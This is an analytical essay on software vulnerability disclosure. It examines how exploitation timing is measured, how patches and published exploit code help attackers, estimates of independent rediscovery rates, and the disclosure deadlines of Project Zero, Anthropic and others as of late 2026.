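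Catalogues of exploited flaws, which Mosk used, also often record when someone listed a flaw rather than when attacks on it began. Fewer than a quarter of the exploitation dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected came from first-hand observations of an attack, and nearly all of those observations came from one organisation's honeypots.

These dates can depend heavily on how closely security teams monitor a product, as Mosk's figures show. Attackers eventually exploited 2.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws from before the launch and 1.6% of the Chinese firms'. Among the exploited flaws, the first evidence of an attack typically appeared on the day of publication for the Glasswing firms and 175 days later for the Chinese firms. CISA listed 72% of the exploited Glasswing flaws and only 6% of the Chinese ones. Many of the Chinese flaws were in routers and cameras, which few security teams monitor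 closely, and Mosk concludes that people notice attacks on these products later.

The Glasswing firms' own staff also detect some of the attacks on their products. If those staff were busy with hundreds of new flaws in the summer of 2026, they may have missed attacks they would otherwise have caught. The recorded number of exploited flaws could then have stayed level while the real number rose. Mosk got similar results using only CISA's catalogue, which depends less on any one vendor's reports but also omits attacks that nobody noticed.

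Sometimes the attack causes the publication. A company notices a break-in, works out which flaw the attacker used and tells the vendor, who announces it. Of the exploited Glasswing flaws from before the launch, more than half were already under attack when they became public. Many attacks therefore fall close to the date of publication, and someone counting them could easily blame the announcement for attacks that led to it.

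A fairer comparison would use the same method to look for attacks before and after publication. Firms could store their raw network traffic, as the honeypot operators did, and search all of it again once a good signature exists. An attack from the month before publication would then be about as likely to turn up as one from the month after. Storing that much traffic is expensive, and firms would have to keep it for a long time, since the average zero-day attack Bilge and Dumitras found lasted 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw.

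## How much do patches and published exploit code help attackers?

Most studies of attacks treat publication as a single event, but disclosures vary in how much they reveal about a flaw. The vendor of the mail server could announce only that version 4 has a serious flaw in how it handles attachments. It could also describe the flaw or release a patch, and anyone with working exploit code could post it. Each of these reduces the work left for attackers.

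| What people publish | What an attacker still has to do | What a customer gains |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that the flaw exists | Find the flaw, with a hint about where to look | A reason to switch off attachments |
| A description | Write an exploit | A way to judge which servers are at risk |
| A patch | Work out what changed and why, then write an exploit | A repaired server |
| Working exploit code | Find servers that are still vulnerable | A way to test whether the patch worked |

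How much a patch or published exploit code helps depends on the attacker's skill. Published code saves two days for an expert who could have written the exploit in that time, but it makes the attack possible for someone who could never have written it. Customers can usually manage without the exploit code, but they need the patch, so the vendor can't withhold it for long.

### A patch shows where the flaw was

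Anyone who has both the old and the patched code can compare them, even after a silent fix. For the mail server, the comparison would show a new check on the length of file names, and a programmer could guess that the old version mishandles long ones. Open-source projects often reveal flaws early, because developers may correct the public code well before they release a version that users can install.

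Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Pocevolve*, measured how long before a CVE's publication its fix was dated. From the 359,627 CVE records that existed in June 2026, they took those that linked to a fix on the code-sharing site GitHub and retrieved the fixes for 26,803 flaws. In 97.1% of these cases, the fix was dated before the CVE was published. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147.

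Supporters of coordinated disclosure want a vulnerability to be fixed before it is published. With open-source software, the fix itself can give attackers the first hint of the flaw, because the corrected code may be public for weeks before users hear that they need to update.

The sample covers only about 7% of all CVEs, and nearly all of it is probably open-source code. The true gaps may also be shorter than 18 days. Developers can prepare a fix privately and publish it later, which makes the date on the fix too early, and a project may warn users on its own website before the CVE appears. An attacker also has to spot the fix among many ordinary changes, which is harder if the developers don't mention security.

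A fix can reveal more to attackers if it comes with a test, because a test that helps users check the fix can also show how to trigger the flaw. Tran and his colleagues found that 70.2% of the fixes they studied came without a test file.

### How soon exploit code appears

Nobody publishes exploit code for most flaws. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, searched two common public collections of exploits for 75,807 CVEs from a six-year period and found code for 3,164 of them, or about 4%. The median time until the code appeared was 2 days, but the mean was 91 days.

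Half of the exploits therefore appeared within 2 days, and the other half must have taken at least 180 days on average for the mean to be 91. A company that expected three months before exploit code appeared would be far too late for most of these flaws.

Even the 2-day median depends on the records used. For flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that the first public exploit typically came 610 days after disclosure. It seems unlikely that people take so much longer to publish code for these flaws. More likely, the database dates an exploit from its entry in a public collection or a post on a messaging channel, and misses earlier code published elsewhere.

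People also choose which flaws to write exploits for. Householder and colleagues found that some types of flaw were much more likely than others to get public exploit code, and that flaws with higher severity scores were slightly more likely to get it.

### Exploit code before the patch

The best-known study of early exploit code came from Kenna Security, which sold a service that helped companies decide which flaws to fix first. Kenna paid the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse its data. The first results, published in 2020 in *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6*, covered 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks happened 47 days earlier on average, and companies were slower to install the patch.

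Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) covered flaws published since 2017 and used data from nearly 500 organisations. The head start in this data was 98 days. Kenna warned against relying much on either number, because the head start kept growing the longer the company tracked the flaws.

More seriously, both reports counted the days from the patch. Suppose attacks on a flaw always begin 40 days after it becomes public. If the vendor releases a patch the day the flaw becomes public, attacks begin 40 days after the patch. If someone publishes exploit code first and the vendor takes 47 days to respond, attacks begin 7 days before the patch. The results differ by 47 days, although attackers took 40 days in both cases. Late patches are bad for customers, but some of the head start may have come from them rather than from the exploit code.

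The second report also tested whether companies fixed their machines sooner when exploit code came out before the patch. They took 63 days on average, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. Both figures count from the CVE's publication, so companies may have been slower only because they had no patch to install at first. That can't explain the slower installation in the first report, which counted from the patch's release.

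The mix of products might explain both results. In the second report, companies took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP products. If people published early exploit code more often for products that are hard to update, that could easily produce a 10-day difference.

Kenna Security treated this result as evidence against the claim that early exploit code leads to quicker patches. But the company had measured how fast customers installed patches, not how fast vendors wrote them. A vendor under pressure could release its patch a month sooner while its customers took just as long to install it.

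### Earlier attacks or earlier detection

If published code helped security companies write signatures sooner, some of the head start might only be earlier detection. Kenna Security compared the dates of attacks and signatures to check this. For 17% of exploited flaws, the first detected attack came on the day the signature went into use, which suggests that some of those attacks had already begun undetected. But attacks detected on the day a signature went into use made up less than 0.2% of all detected attacks, and the company concluded that earlier detection explained little of the head start.

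The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because attacks that had been going on steadily before anyone could detect them would produce much the same result. The attacks were spread over up to two years, and an even spread over two years would put about 0.14% of them on any one day. The timing of the signatures is better evidence. They tended to arrive later when the exploit code came before the patch, so earlier signatures are unlikely to explain the earlier attacks.

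### Flaws with public code attract more attacks

The largest differences were between exploited flaws that had public exploit code at some point and those that never did. Kenna Security recorded almost 15 times as much attack activity against the flaws with public code, at six times as many organisations. The difference was nearly thirtyfold for flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely.

The report's other figures imply that attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws that had public exploit code and under 3% of the rest. Still, about two thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code. Attackers had evidently written their own exploits for these or obtained them privately.

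It is hard to say how much of the fifteenfold difference the exploit code caused. People may prefer to write exploits for flaws in popular products that are easy to attack, and they sometimes write them because attacks have already begun. In the 2019 sample, about a fifth of the first attacks came before the code was published.

A few widely attacked flaws may also account for most of the difference, because an average across uneven numbers can depend on a few large ones. For three quarters of the 473 flaws in the first report, fewer than 1 in 11,000 organisations detected attacks on the flaw, while for about 6%, at least 1 in 100 did.

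Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, found no consistent link between the release of exploit code and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Mandiant analyzed 138 exploited flaws from 2023. Attackers had used 97 of them before a patch existed, and the remaining 41 are too few to easily show a moderate effect after a patch's release.

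The two companies also measured different things. Kenna's fifteenfold figure measures the amount of attack activity, while Mandiant looked at when attacks began. Public code may do more to spread an attack than to start it. That would also fit Mosk's finding that after Project Glasswing, more flaws had public exploit code but the number attackers exploited did not noticeably change.

### Withholding code after the patch

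Kenna Security advised researchers to wait longer after a patch is released before publishing exploit code. In its first report, Kenna found that companies took about a month to patch half of their vulnerable machines and about five months to reach 80%. Code published on the same day as the patch therefore reaches attackers while most machines are still exposed. In its second report, Kenna praised Project Zero for adding a 30-day wait before publishing details, but the team has since decided to drop that wait.

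Waiting to publish exploit code helps more when attackers need longer to write an exploit from the patch alone. If they need a month, half of the machines are patched by the time they finish. If they need an hour, almost none are, and withholding the code protects companies only from people who couldn't write it themselves.

In 2026, the security practitioner Himanshu Anand reported turning a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes with the help of a language model. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how often the approach fails or how well it would work for someone with less experience. But if unskilled attackers could do this reliably, withholding exploit code would protect hardly anyone once the patch was out, and it would still deprive companies of code they could use to test their own machines.

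### How the time to exploit fell below zero

Mandiant also publishes a widely quoted series on the mean number of days from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw. The figure is negative when, on average, the attack comes before the patch. The table's first three rows come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, and the last two come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

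| Period | Mean time to exploit, in days |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) concluded from the latest mean, −7 days, that attacks routinely begin before there is a patch. That may be true, but a negative mean doesn't show it. The mean would also be −7 if attackers started exploiting nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it. The 2023 mean is misleading in the other direction. It was 5 days after the patch, although attackers had exploited 70% of the flaws before a patch existed.

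The mean can also fall without any attacker becoming faster. Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 20 days before the patch and other flaws 30 days after it. If half of the exploited flaws are zero-days, the mean is 5 days. If the share of zero-days rises to 70%, the mean falls to −5 days. The share may rise because attackers find more unknown flaws or because investigators get better at detecting them. Help Net Security mentions better detection as a possible reason for the high share in 2023.

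Unlike many researchers, Mandiant counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch is available, even if the flaw is already public (matthewnichols 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, Google). If a researcher publishes a flaw without warning the vendor and attacks begin the next day, that flaw qualifies. Mandiant's zero-day figures therefore include both flaws that attackers discovered themselves and flaws they may have exploited only after full disclosure.

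Looking only at flaws that attackers first used after the patch gives a better measure of how much patches help them. In Mandiant's 2023 data, the first attack on such a flaw was most likely to come within a month of the patch, and nearly all came within six months. Kenna Security's figures for 2019 imply that about 37% of such flaws were attacked within a month. This fits the idea that attackers learn from patches, although they could also have learned from the security notice or from published exploit code.

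The two companies' figures differ much more for zero-days. Kenna found that attacks began before the patch for 11% of exploited flaws in 2019, and Mandiant found the same for 70% in 2023. Attackers may have changed in those four years, but the companies also collect different data. Mandiant investigates serious break-ins, while much of Kenna's data came from sensors that detect any attempted attack, even on machines that don't run the vulnerable software.

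### The missing dates

In November 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy published a timeline study of the 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities in their database, only 590 of which had the patch and attack dates that these comparisons need. They excluded 135 of the 590 because a catalogue had listed or imported many flaws on the same day, and another 89 because they couldn't tell which date came first. Among the remaining 366, the patch came first 307 times, typically by 188 days, and the attack came first 59 times, typically by 7.6 days.

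They kept the two groups apart because an average of both wouldn't describe either one. But even the 7.6 days isn't a reliable measure of how long attackers had before a patch. In 50 of the 59 cases, the attack date is only the date a catalogue listed the flaw. The real attack probably began earlier, which would make the measured gap too short. In 42 cases, the patch date comes from Red Hat, which packages other people's open-source software. The original developers may have released their fix months before, which would make the measured gap too long. It's therefore unclear whether 7.6 days is too low or too high.

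Late listing dates can also make exploit code look like the cause of attacks. *KEVology*, an analysis of CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws by the security vendor runZero, found that ready-made attack tools often existed days, weeks or years before CISA listed the flaw. Someone who treated the listing date as the date of the first attack would conclude that the tools came first, even if attackers had been using the flaw before the tools existed.

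Small errors in the records had large effects on the results. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy stopped counting the publication of exploit code as an attack, the number of flaws that seemed to have been exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. The typical delay between an attack and a later patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. They recommend that catalogues publish the date of the first observed attack separately from the date they listed the flaw, and that developers include each fix's release date in the vulnerability's public record.

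## How likely is an attacker to find the same flaw independently?

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until an attacker finds it. In the payroll example, telling only the vendor did as much harm as publishing at once when attackers needed about 32 days on average to find the flaw themselves, which gave them a 94% chance of finding it during the vendor's 90 days of work. If half of the customers could switch off the vulnerable feature, the two options did equal harm when that chance was 58%.

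Published estimates of the real chance are far lower, mostly between 1% and 20% over 90 days. But nearly all of them come from people who reported the flaws they found, and they date from before AI models could search for flaws.

### Rescorla's argument for leaving flaws alone

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2005) asked whether looking for flaws was worth the effort. He imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw in a popular program. If she tells the vendor, it releases a fix and a public notice together, and attackers go after customers who are slow to install the fix. If she says nothing, there may never be any attacks. But if an attacker also finds the flaw, he can use it in secret until somebody notices, and then the public attacks follow anyway.

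Let C_pub be the damage from public attacks, C_priv the damage from secret ones, and p the chance that an attacker finds the flaw. Telling the vendor reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p has to be above 91% if the secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as the public ones, and above 50% if they do equal damage. This argument applies to coordinated disclosure as well as full disclosure, because both end with a public notice.

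Rescorla thought that the chance of someone else finding the same flaw depended on how many flaws a program has. If it has ten thousand and people find a few dozen at random, two people will rarely find the same one. Fixing those few dozen would also barely improve the program. He therefore checked whether people found fewer new flaws as a program aged, which would suggest that the flaws were running out.

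His data came from ICAT, a US government index of known flaws. He kept 1,391 flaws and dated each one from the release of the earliest version known to contain it. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, he found no reliable decline in the number of flaws discovered each quarter. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data also produced a decline, but that method exaggerates it, since a program released in 2000 could not have a five-year-old flaw by 2002. Even with that exaggeration, people took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws.

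If people eventually find every flaw, p is 1 and telling the vendor looks like the right choice. Rescorla answered that later harm is better than the same harm now, and he discounted future harm as economists discount money. At a discount rate of 3% a year, waiting reduced the expected harm by 11%. Telling the vendor would then be worthwhile only if secret attacks added at least 12% to the damage from public ones. He doubted that they would, partly because of an estimate that attackers' secrets leak after about a month. Bilge and Dumitras later found zero-day attacks that had stayed secret for much longer on average, though most were small.

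Rescorla's steady rate of discovery, like Ranum's constant one, is weak evidence that there are many flaws, because the rate also depends on how many people are searching, which Rescorla acknowledged he had no measure of. His argument also assumes that people find flaws in roughly random order. If everyone starts looking in the same places, they will often find the same flaws, even if there are many others.

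### Ozment's reply

Andy Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for rediscoveries among 182 flaws whose finders Microsoft had named in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Ozment read the finders' own notices and wrote to some of the finders to rule out joint work. For 14 of the flaws, or 7.7%, at least two people had independently reported the flaw before Microsoft released a fix. The true share was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and people had little reason to report a flaw after the fix.

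He suggested several reasons why different people find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and the part of a program that matters for security may be small. They also follow trends in which software to examine. Between August and October 2004, for example, people published 22 flaws in graphics libraries, the shared code that programs use to open image files.

Ozment was right that he had conclusively disproved the assumption that rediscovery was rare enough to ignore, but 7.7% is far below the 50% or more that Rescorla's inequality requires. The two figures cover different periods, however. Ozment counted rediscoveries made while Microsoft was working on a fix, which usually took less than three months. A flaw that nobody reports can last for years, and the chance that an attacker finds it keeps growing.

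Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, then repeated Rescorla's test with better data. They used the full code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, to work out when each flaw first appeared. Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 had been there from the beginning. Of those 87, 55 were reported in the first seven six-month periods and only 32 in the last eight. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became less vulnerable.

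This is good evidence that repairing flaws can improve a program, although reports would also fall if people lost interest in looking. It contradicts Rescorla less than it seems to, because Ozment and Schechter estimated that the typical flaw lasted at least 2.6 years, almost the same as his most optimistic figure. If people find half of the remaining flaws every 2.6 years, they find about 6% in 90 days and 74% in five years. At that rate, a short embargo is fairly safe, but keeping a flaw secret permanently is much riskier.

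### Two estimates from 2017

Intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret so they can break into foreign computers. This leaves their own citizens exposed if somebody else finds the same flaws. In 2017, two groups of researchers made widely different estimates of how often that happens.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. It estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the study's figure was less than 1% for the first 90 days and 40% for the whole 14 years.

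Another of their results suggests faster rediscovery. They estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. Their model assumes a constant chance of discovery, which would be about 13.5% a year. The estimate covers only the 127 exploits with usable dates, which may explain part of the difference.

*Taking Stock*, a Harvard study by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), used vendors' bug records to count how often a second party reported a serious flaw before the fix was public. This happened for 12.7% of 2,679 flaws. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, it was only 2 flaws out of 57, but those records are incomplete. For example, a Google researcher and a Finnish company found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them.

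The first version of the Harvard study gave higher figures, and reviewers objected to how it counted duplicates. Some of the duplicates in Chrome's records were repeat reports of a flaw by Google's automatic testing system or by the same person. Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand and published a revision three months later, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

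Herr and colleagues also dropped a claim from their original abstract that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. To get this figure, they had applied their rates to an outside estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency (NSA) held, without knowing whether those flaws were similar to the ones they had studied. In the revised version, outsiders still can't fully check the Android rate, which is the highest, because a Google employee compiled the data partly from an internal system.

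The RAND researchers measured how often a flaw in a private stockpile became public, while the Harvard researchers measured how often two people reported the same flaw to its vendor. Exploit builders have good reason to choose flaws that others are unlikely to find, and bug records include many that are easier to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find flaws, told the Harvard researchers that the most severe flaws reported to it had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, compared with 28.1% for the next level down.

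Neither study counted the finders who matter most, those who keep the flaw secret. Jason Healey of Columbia University pointed out in The Intercept (2017) that critics of stockpiles worry about foreign agencies and criminals who do this. The RAND researchers could detect a second finder only if the flaw became public.

*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation by Ablon, Herr and colleagues, gives two possible explanations for a low rate of independent rediscovery. Flaws may be hard to find, so a secret flaw is likely to stay secret. Or there may be so many flaws that attackers can easily find a different one, in which case fixing any single flaw protects users very little.

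### The chance within 90 days

The annual rates need converting before they can be compared with the payroll example. If the chance of rediscovery is a over a year and stays constant from day to day, the chance over 90 days is

1 − (1 − a)^(90/365)

The table compares this with the rates that the researchers measured over about 90 days.

| Flaws | Chance in a year | In 90 days, at a constant rate | In 90 days, as measured |
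|---|---|---|---|
| Private stockpile | 5.7% | 1.4% | Under 1% |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Firefox | 14.0% | 3.7% | No figure |
| Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

The measured figures for Chrome and Android are more than three times as high as the constant-rate ones, because most second reports came within a month of the first. Second reports come early partly because people stop reporting a flaw once its fix is public. The "annual" rates are therefore closer to the share of flaws that somebody reported again before the fix. If Chrome's fixes took 60 days, a 10.8% chance of a second report in that time would be equivalent, at the same rate, to about 16% in 90 days and 50% in a year.

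Even so, all these figures are far below the break-even chances of 94% and 58%. Suppose that everyone who rediscovered an Android flaw was an attacker who found it on the first day. Customers would then spend an average of 18 days under attack during a 90-day embargo, compared with 60 days after immediate publication. On this evidence, a researcher who trusts the vendor to fix the flaw within 90 days should usually wait.

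The calculation assumes that no attacker knew of the flaw before she did. If the flaw is five years old, a rate of 5.7% a year implies a 25% chance that somebody had already found it, and a rate of 21.9% implies a 71% chance. Immediate publication is better if the chance that attackers already know of the flaw exceeds about two thirds, so the higher rate would narrowly favour it. But that rate is probably too high for a flaw that has survived five years, which is likely to be harder to find than most. Many of the people who might have found it would also have reported it.

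### Duplicate reports in 2026

Rediscovery now seems to be more common, although nobody has published a rate comparable with those from 2017. In November 2026, Google's *Expanding Transparency* stated that the company's reward programme was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and linked this to researchers' use of AI. This is a count, so it doesn't show how much the chance of rediscovery has changed. If the total number of reports also rose 15-fold, the share that are duplicates would be the same as in 2023.

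Anthropic reported in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that flaws are rediscovered more often as models improve, and gave this as a reason for shortening its deadlines. It reasoned that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, but it gave no figures.

According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries (22.5%) in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws from Project Glasswing were duplicates. The article doesn't explain what they duplicated. Some may match reports from outsiders, while others may come from the same model finding the same flaw in two scans, which would not be independent rediscovery. The article's figures are also inconsistent, since it reports 1,668 duplicates added since September, more than the total of 1,654.

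In April 2026, Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online store for free. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. A staff member who sorted the reports said that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days.

Anand asked how many other people had found the flaw and kept quiet. If there was one attacker for every ten honest finders, ten finds in 42 days would mean that an attacker found the flaw about every 42 days. With the payroll example's figures, secrecy would still be slightly better than immediate publication, but immediate publication would be better if half the customers could switch off the vulnerable feature. However, this was only one flaw, and probably an easy one to find. Anand presumably chose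 to write about it because the number of reports was so unusual.

In a second case from the same spring, an embargo failed within hours. Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days, but other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Another serious Linux flaw, Copy Fail, had become public a week earlier and may have prompted several people to search for similar ones. If so, rediscovery was much more likely that week than usual.

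### Honest finders and attackers

Even an accurate rate of duplicate reports would not show how often attackers find the same flaws. Rewards draw honest researchers to products whose vendors pay, and to flaws that are quick to demonstrate. Attackers may prefer products that nobody pays researchers to examine, such as a neglected router. An attacker with one reliable way into a company also has little reason to look for more, unlike a researcher paid per flaw.

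Counts of duplicate reports can easily overstate how likely attackers are to find the same flaw. Herr and colleagues noted that some finders submit the same flaw under several names in the hope of being paid more than once. AI tools add reports of flaws that aren't real. In November 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, said that 19 of the 34 reports from Anthropic he had analysed did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Several people reporting the same harmless bug would raise the duplicate count without putting any user at risk.

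The counts can also be too low, because they leave out everyone who keeps a flaw secret and everyone who finds it during the patch gap. Duplicates from shared tools are probably the most worrying. If ten researchers find a flaw because they all asked similar models to examine the same code, an attacker with access to one of those models could find it the same way.

Frequent rediscovery by honest people can also make one person's silence less harmful. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) explains that the value of a report depends on the chance that attackers would exploit the flaw before another honest finder reported it. If one finder in eleven is an attacker, the chance that the next finder is an attacker is about 9%, no matter how soon the next finder arrives. But once the vendor knows about the flaw, further honest reports do little to protect users,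 and faster discovery mainly gives attackers more chances to find the flaw before it is fixed.

A direct measurement would compare attackers' stockpiles of flaws with the flaws that other people have found. Outsiders rarely see such stockpiles, but a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools. Herr and colleagues looked at five serious flaws from the leak and found that somebody had already caught attackers using one of them, and that the vendor had then fixed it. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they warned against relying on it because nobody outside the NSA knew how many other flaws the agency held.

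## How long should a vendor have before the details are published?

If attackers now find the same flaws sooner, as Google and Anthropic believe, an embargo protects users for less time, but vendors still need time to write and test a fix. People who report flaws have to weigh how soon attackers will find them against how long a fix will take, without good measurements of either, and their deadlines have ranged from 45 days to none.

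Since 2000, CERT/CC has given vendors 45 days before it publishes the details of a flaw, whether or not they have a fix. It may move the date, for example when a repair needs a change to a technical standard. It described the 45 days as a balance between the public's need to know and the vendor's need for time. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from the people who find them, gives vendors 120 days. It belongs to the security company Trend Micro, whose customers get filters against the flaws in the meantime, so a long wait puts them at less risk than everyone else.

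Google's Project Zero gave vendors 90 days when it started in 2014. In 2021 it adopted a rule it called 90+30. If a vendor fixed a flaw within 90 days, the team held back the technical details for 30 days after the fix so that users had time to install it.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after each report, which vendor and product the report concerned and when the deadline would expire. Tim Willis of the team explained that many fixes were being delayed in passing from one company to another. A chip maker may fix a driver months before the phone makers that use its chips include the fix in their updates. If the phone makers know a report exists, they can ask about it.

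Rain forest puppy had rejected such announcements in 2000 because other people would then go looking for the flaw. Willis expected the notices to draw more public attention to unfixed flaws but thought they would give attackers no real help. That is probably right for a product like Windows, where attackers already assume there are flaws to find. They might learn more from a notice about an obscure driver.

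OpenAI, by contrast, set no deadline by default in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), because it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which could take longer to repair properly. It kept the right to publish when it saw a public interest. A vendor can't plan around a threat that vague, and in the payroll example the vendor that expected no publication was the slowest to fix its flaw.

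### The changes of November 2026

Seventeen months later, Google and Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from the same expectation. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others, effective for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

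Project Zero already published unfixed flaws after 90 days, apart from a 14-day grace period that it has now abolished. The immediate change affects what happens after a fix. The table shows how many days after the report full details normally become public, excluding extensions.

| Policy | Fixed on day 20 | Fixed on day 80 | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 50 | 110 | 90 |
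| Project Zero, now | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 65 | 125 | 90 |
| Anthropic, serious flaws from 2027 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic, other flaws from 2027 | 50 | 45 | 45 |

Under Project Zero's old rule, customers had 30 days to install a fix before the details came out, however quickly the vendor finished it. Now the details come out on day 90, so a fix finished on day 20 gives customers 70 days, and one finished on day 80 gives them 10. This rewards fast vendors, but less so as the deadline gets shorter. In 2028, when the deadline will be 30 days, a fix finished on day 20 will leave customers 10 days, and Kenna Security found that companies took about a month to patch half of their machines.

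Silvanovich thinks that waiting to publish the details after a fix no longer protects anyone, because attackers with language models can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once. In her view, the wait only gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic shortened its wait after a patch from 45 days to 30 but did not drop it. Keeping a wait makes sense if many attackers still can't turn a patch into an exploit, even with a model's help, but neither Anthropic nor Silvanovich's organisation published figures on that.

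Project Zero's other reason is its workload. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old rule, its staff often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed. Now they know the publication date when they send the report, and software can handle the rest. The team still plans to say whether a flaw has been fixed, but the answer won't change the date.

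Both organisations make exceptions. Each allows only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. According to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team has made five other exceptions in 12 years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is more flexible. A maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source project, often as a volunteer) may get a 14-day extension if they are making progress, and there is room to negotiate over unusually complex repairs. The new deadlines also don't cover flaws that an AI model has found and no human has reviewed.

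Anthropic has not always kept its deadlines. In November it acknowledged that it still hadn't published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Anyone who has seen one deadline pass without publication has less reason to believe in the next. Project Zero's deadline is more credible because publication is automatic.

### Less time for serious flaws

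The two organisations also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because severity changes how much damage an attack does and not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. Anthropic gives vendors 15 fewer days for serious flaws.

She may be wrong about the likelihood, since attackers have more reason to search for severe flaws. The little evidence there is suggests otherwise, because in Bugcrowd's figures from 2017, people rediscovered the most severe flaws less often than those one level down. But even if severity makes no difference to discovery, there is a good argument for a shorter deadline for serious flaws, because a vendor should spend more to fix them quickly. In the payroll example, it was best to take 30 days to fix the flaw when a day of attacks cost customers €10,000. If a day cost them €40,000, it would be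 best to take 15 days.

But somebody has to decide which flaws are serious, and raters can disagree. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for the flaws that both Anthropic's model Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity concluded that Claude exaggerates. However, the outside security firms that check Claude's findings for Anthropic gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of the cases they reviewed. The maintainers' ratings may be lower because they know better how people use their software, or because they don't like to call their own flaws critical.

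Anthropic usually defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a flaw as medium. A single deadline for all flaws removes this reason to argue about ratings. Project Zero says it reports only flaws with a substantial security impact, so it probably loses little by treating them all alike. Anthropic also reports many minor flaws, so it has more to gain from setting different deadlines by severity.

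### The five-day embargo on Dirty Frag

Even a very short embargo can fail, as happened with the Linux flaw Dirty Frag. Hyunwoo Kim reported it to the system's maintainers on 30 April 2026, according to The Record. He then agreed a five-day embargo, ending on 12 May, with the distributors, who package Linux for users. Somebody else published an exploit on 7 May, within hours of that agreement. Kim consulted the maintainers and published his own account the same day at their request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how distributors then hurried to release patches.

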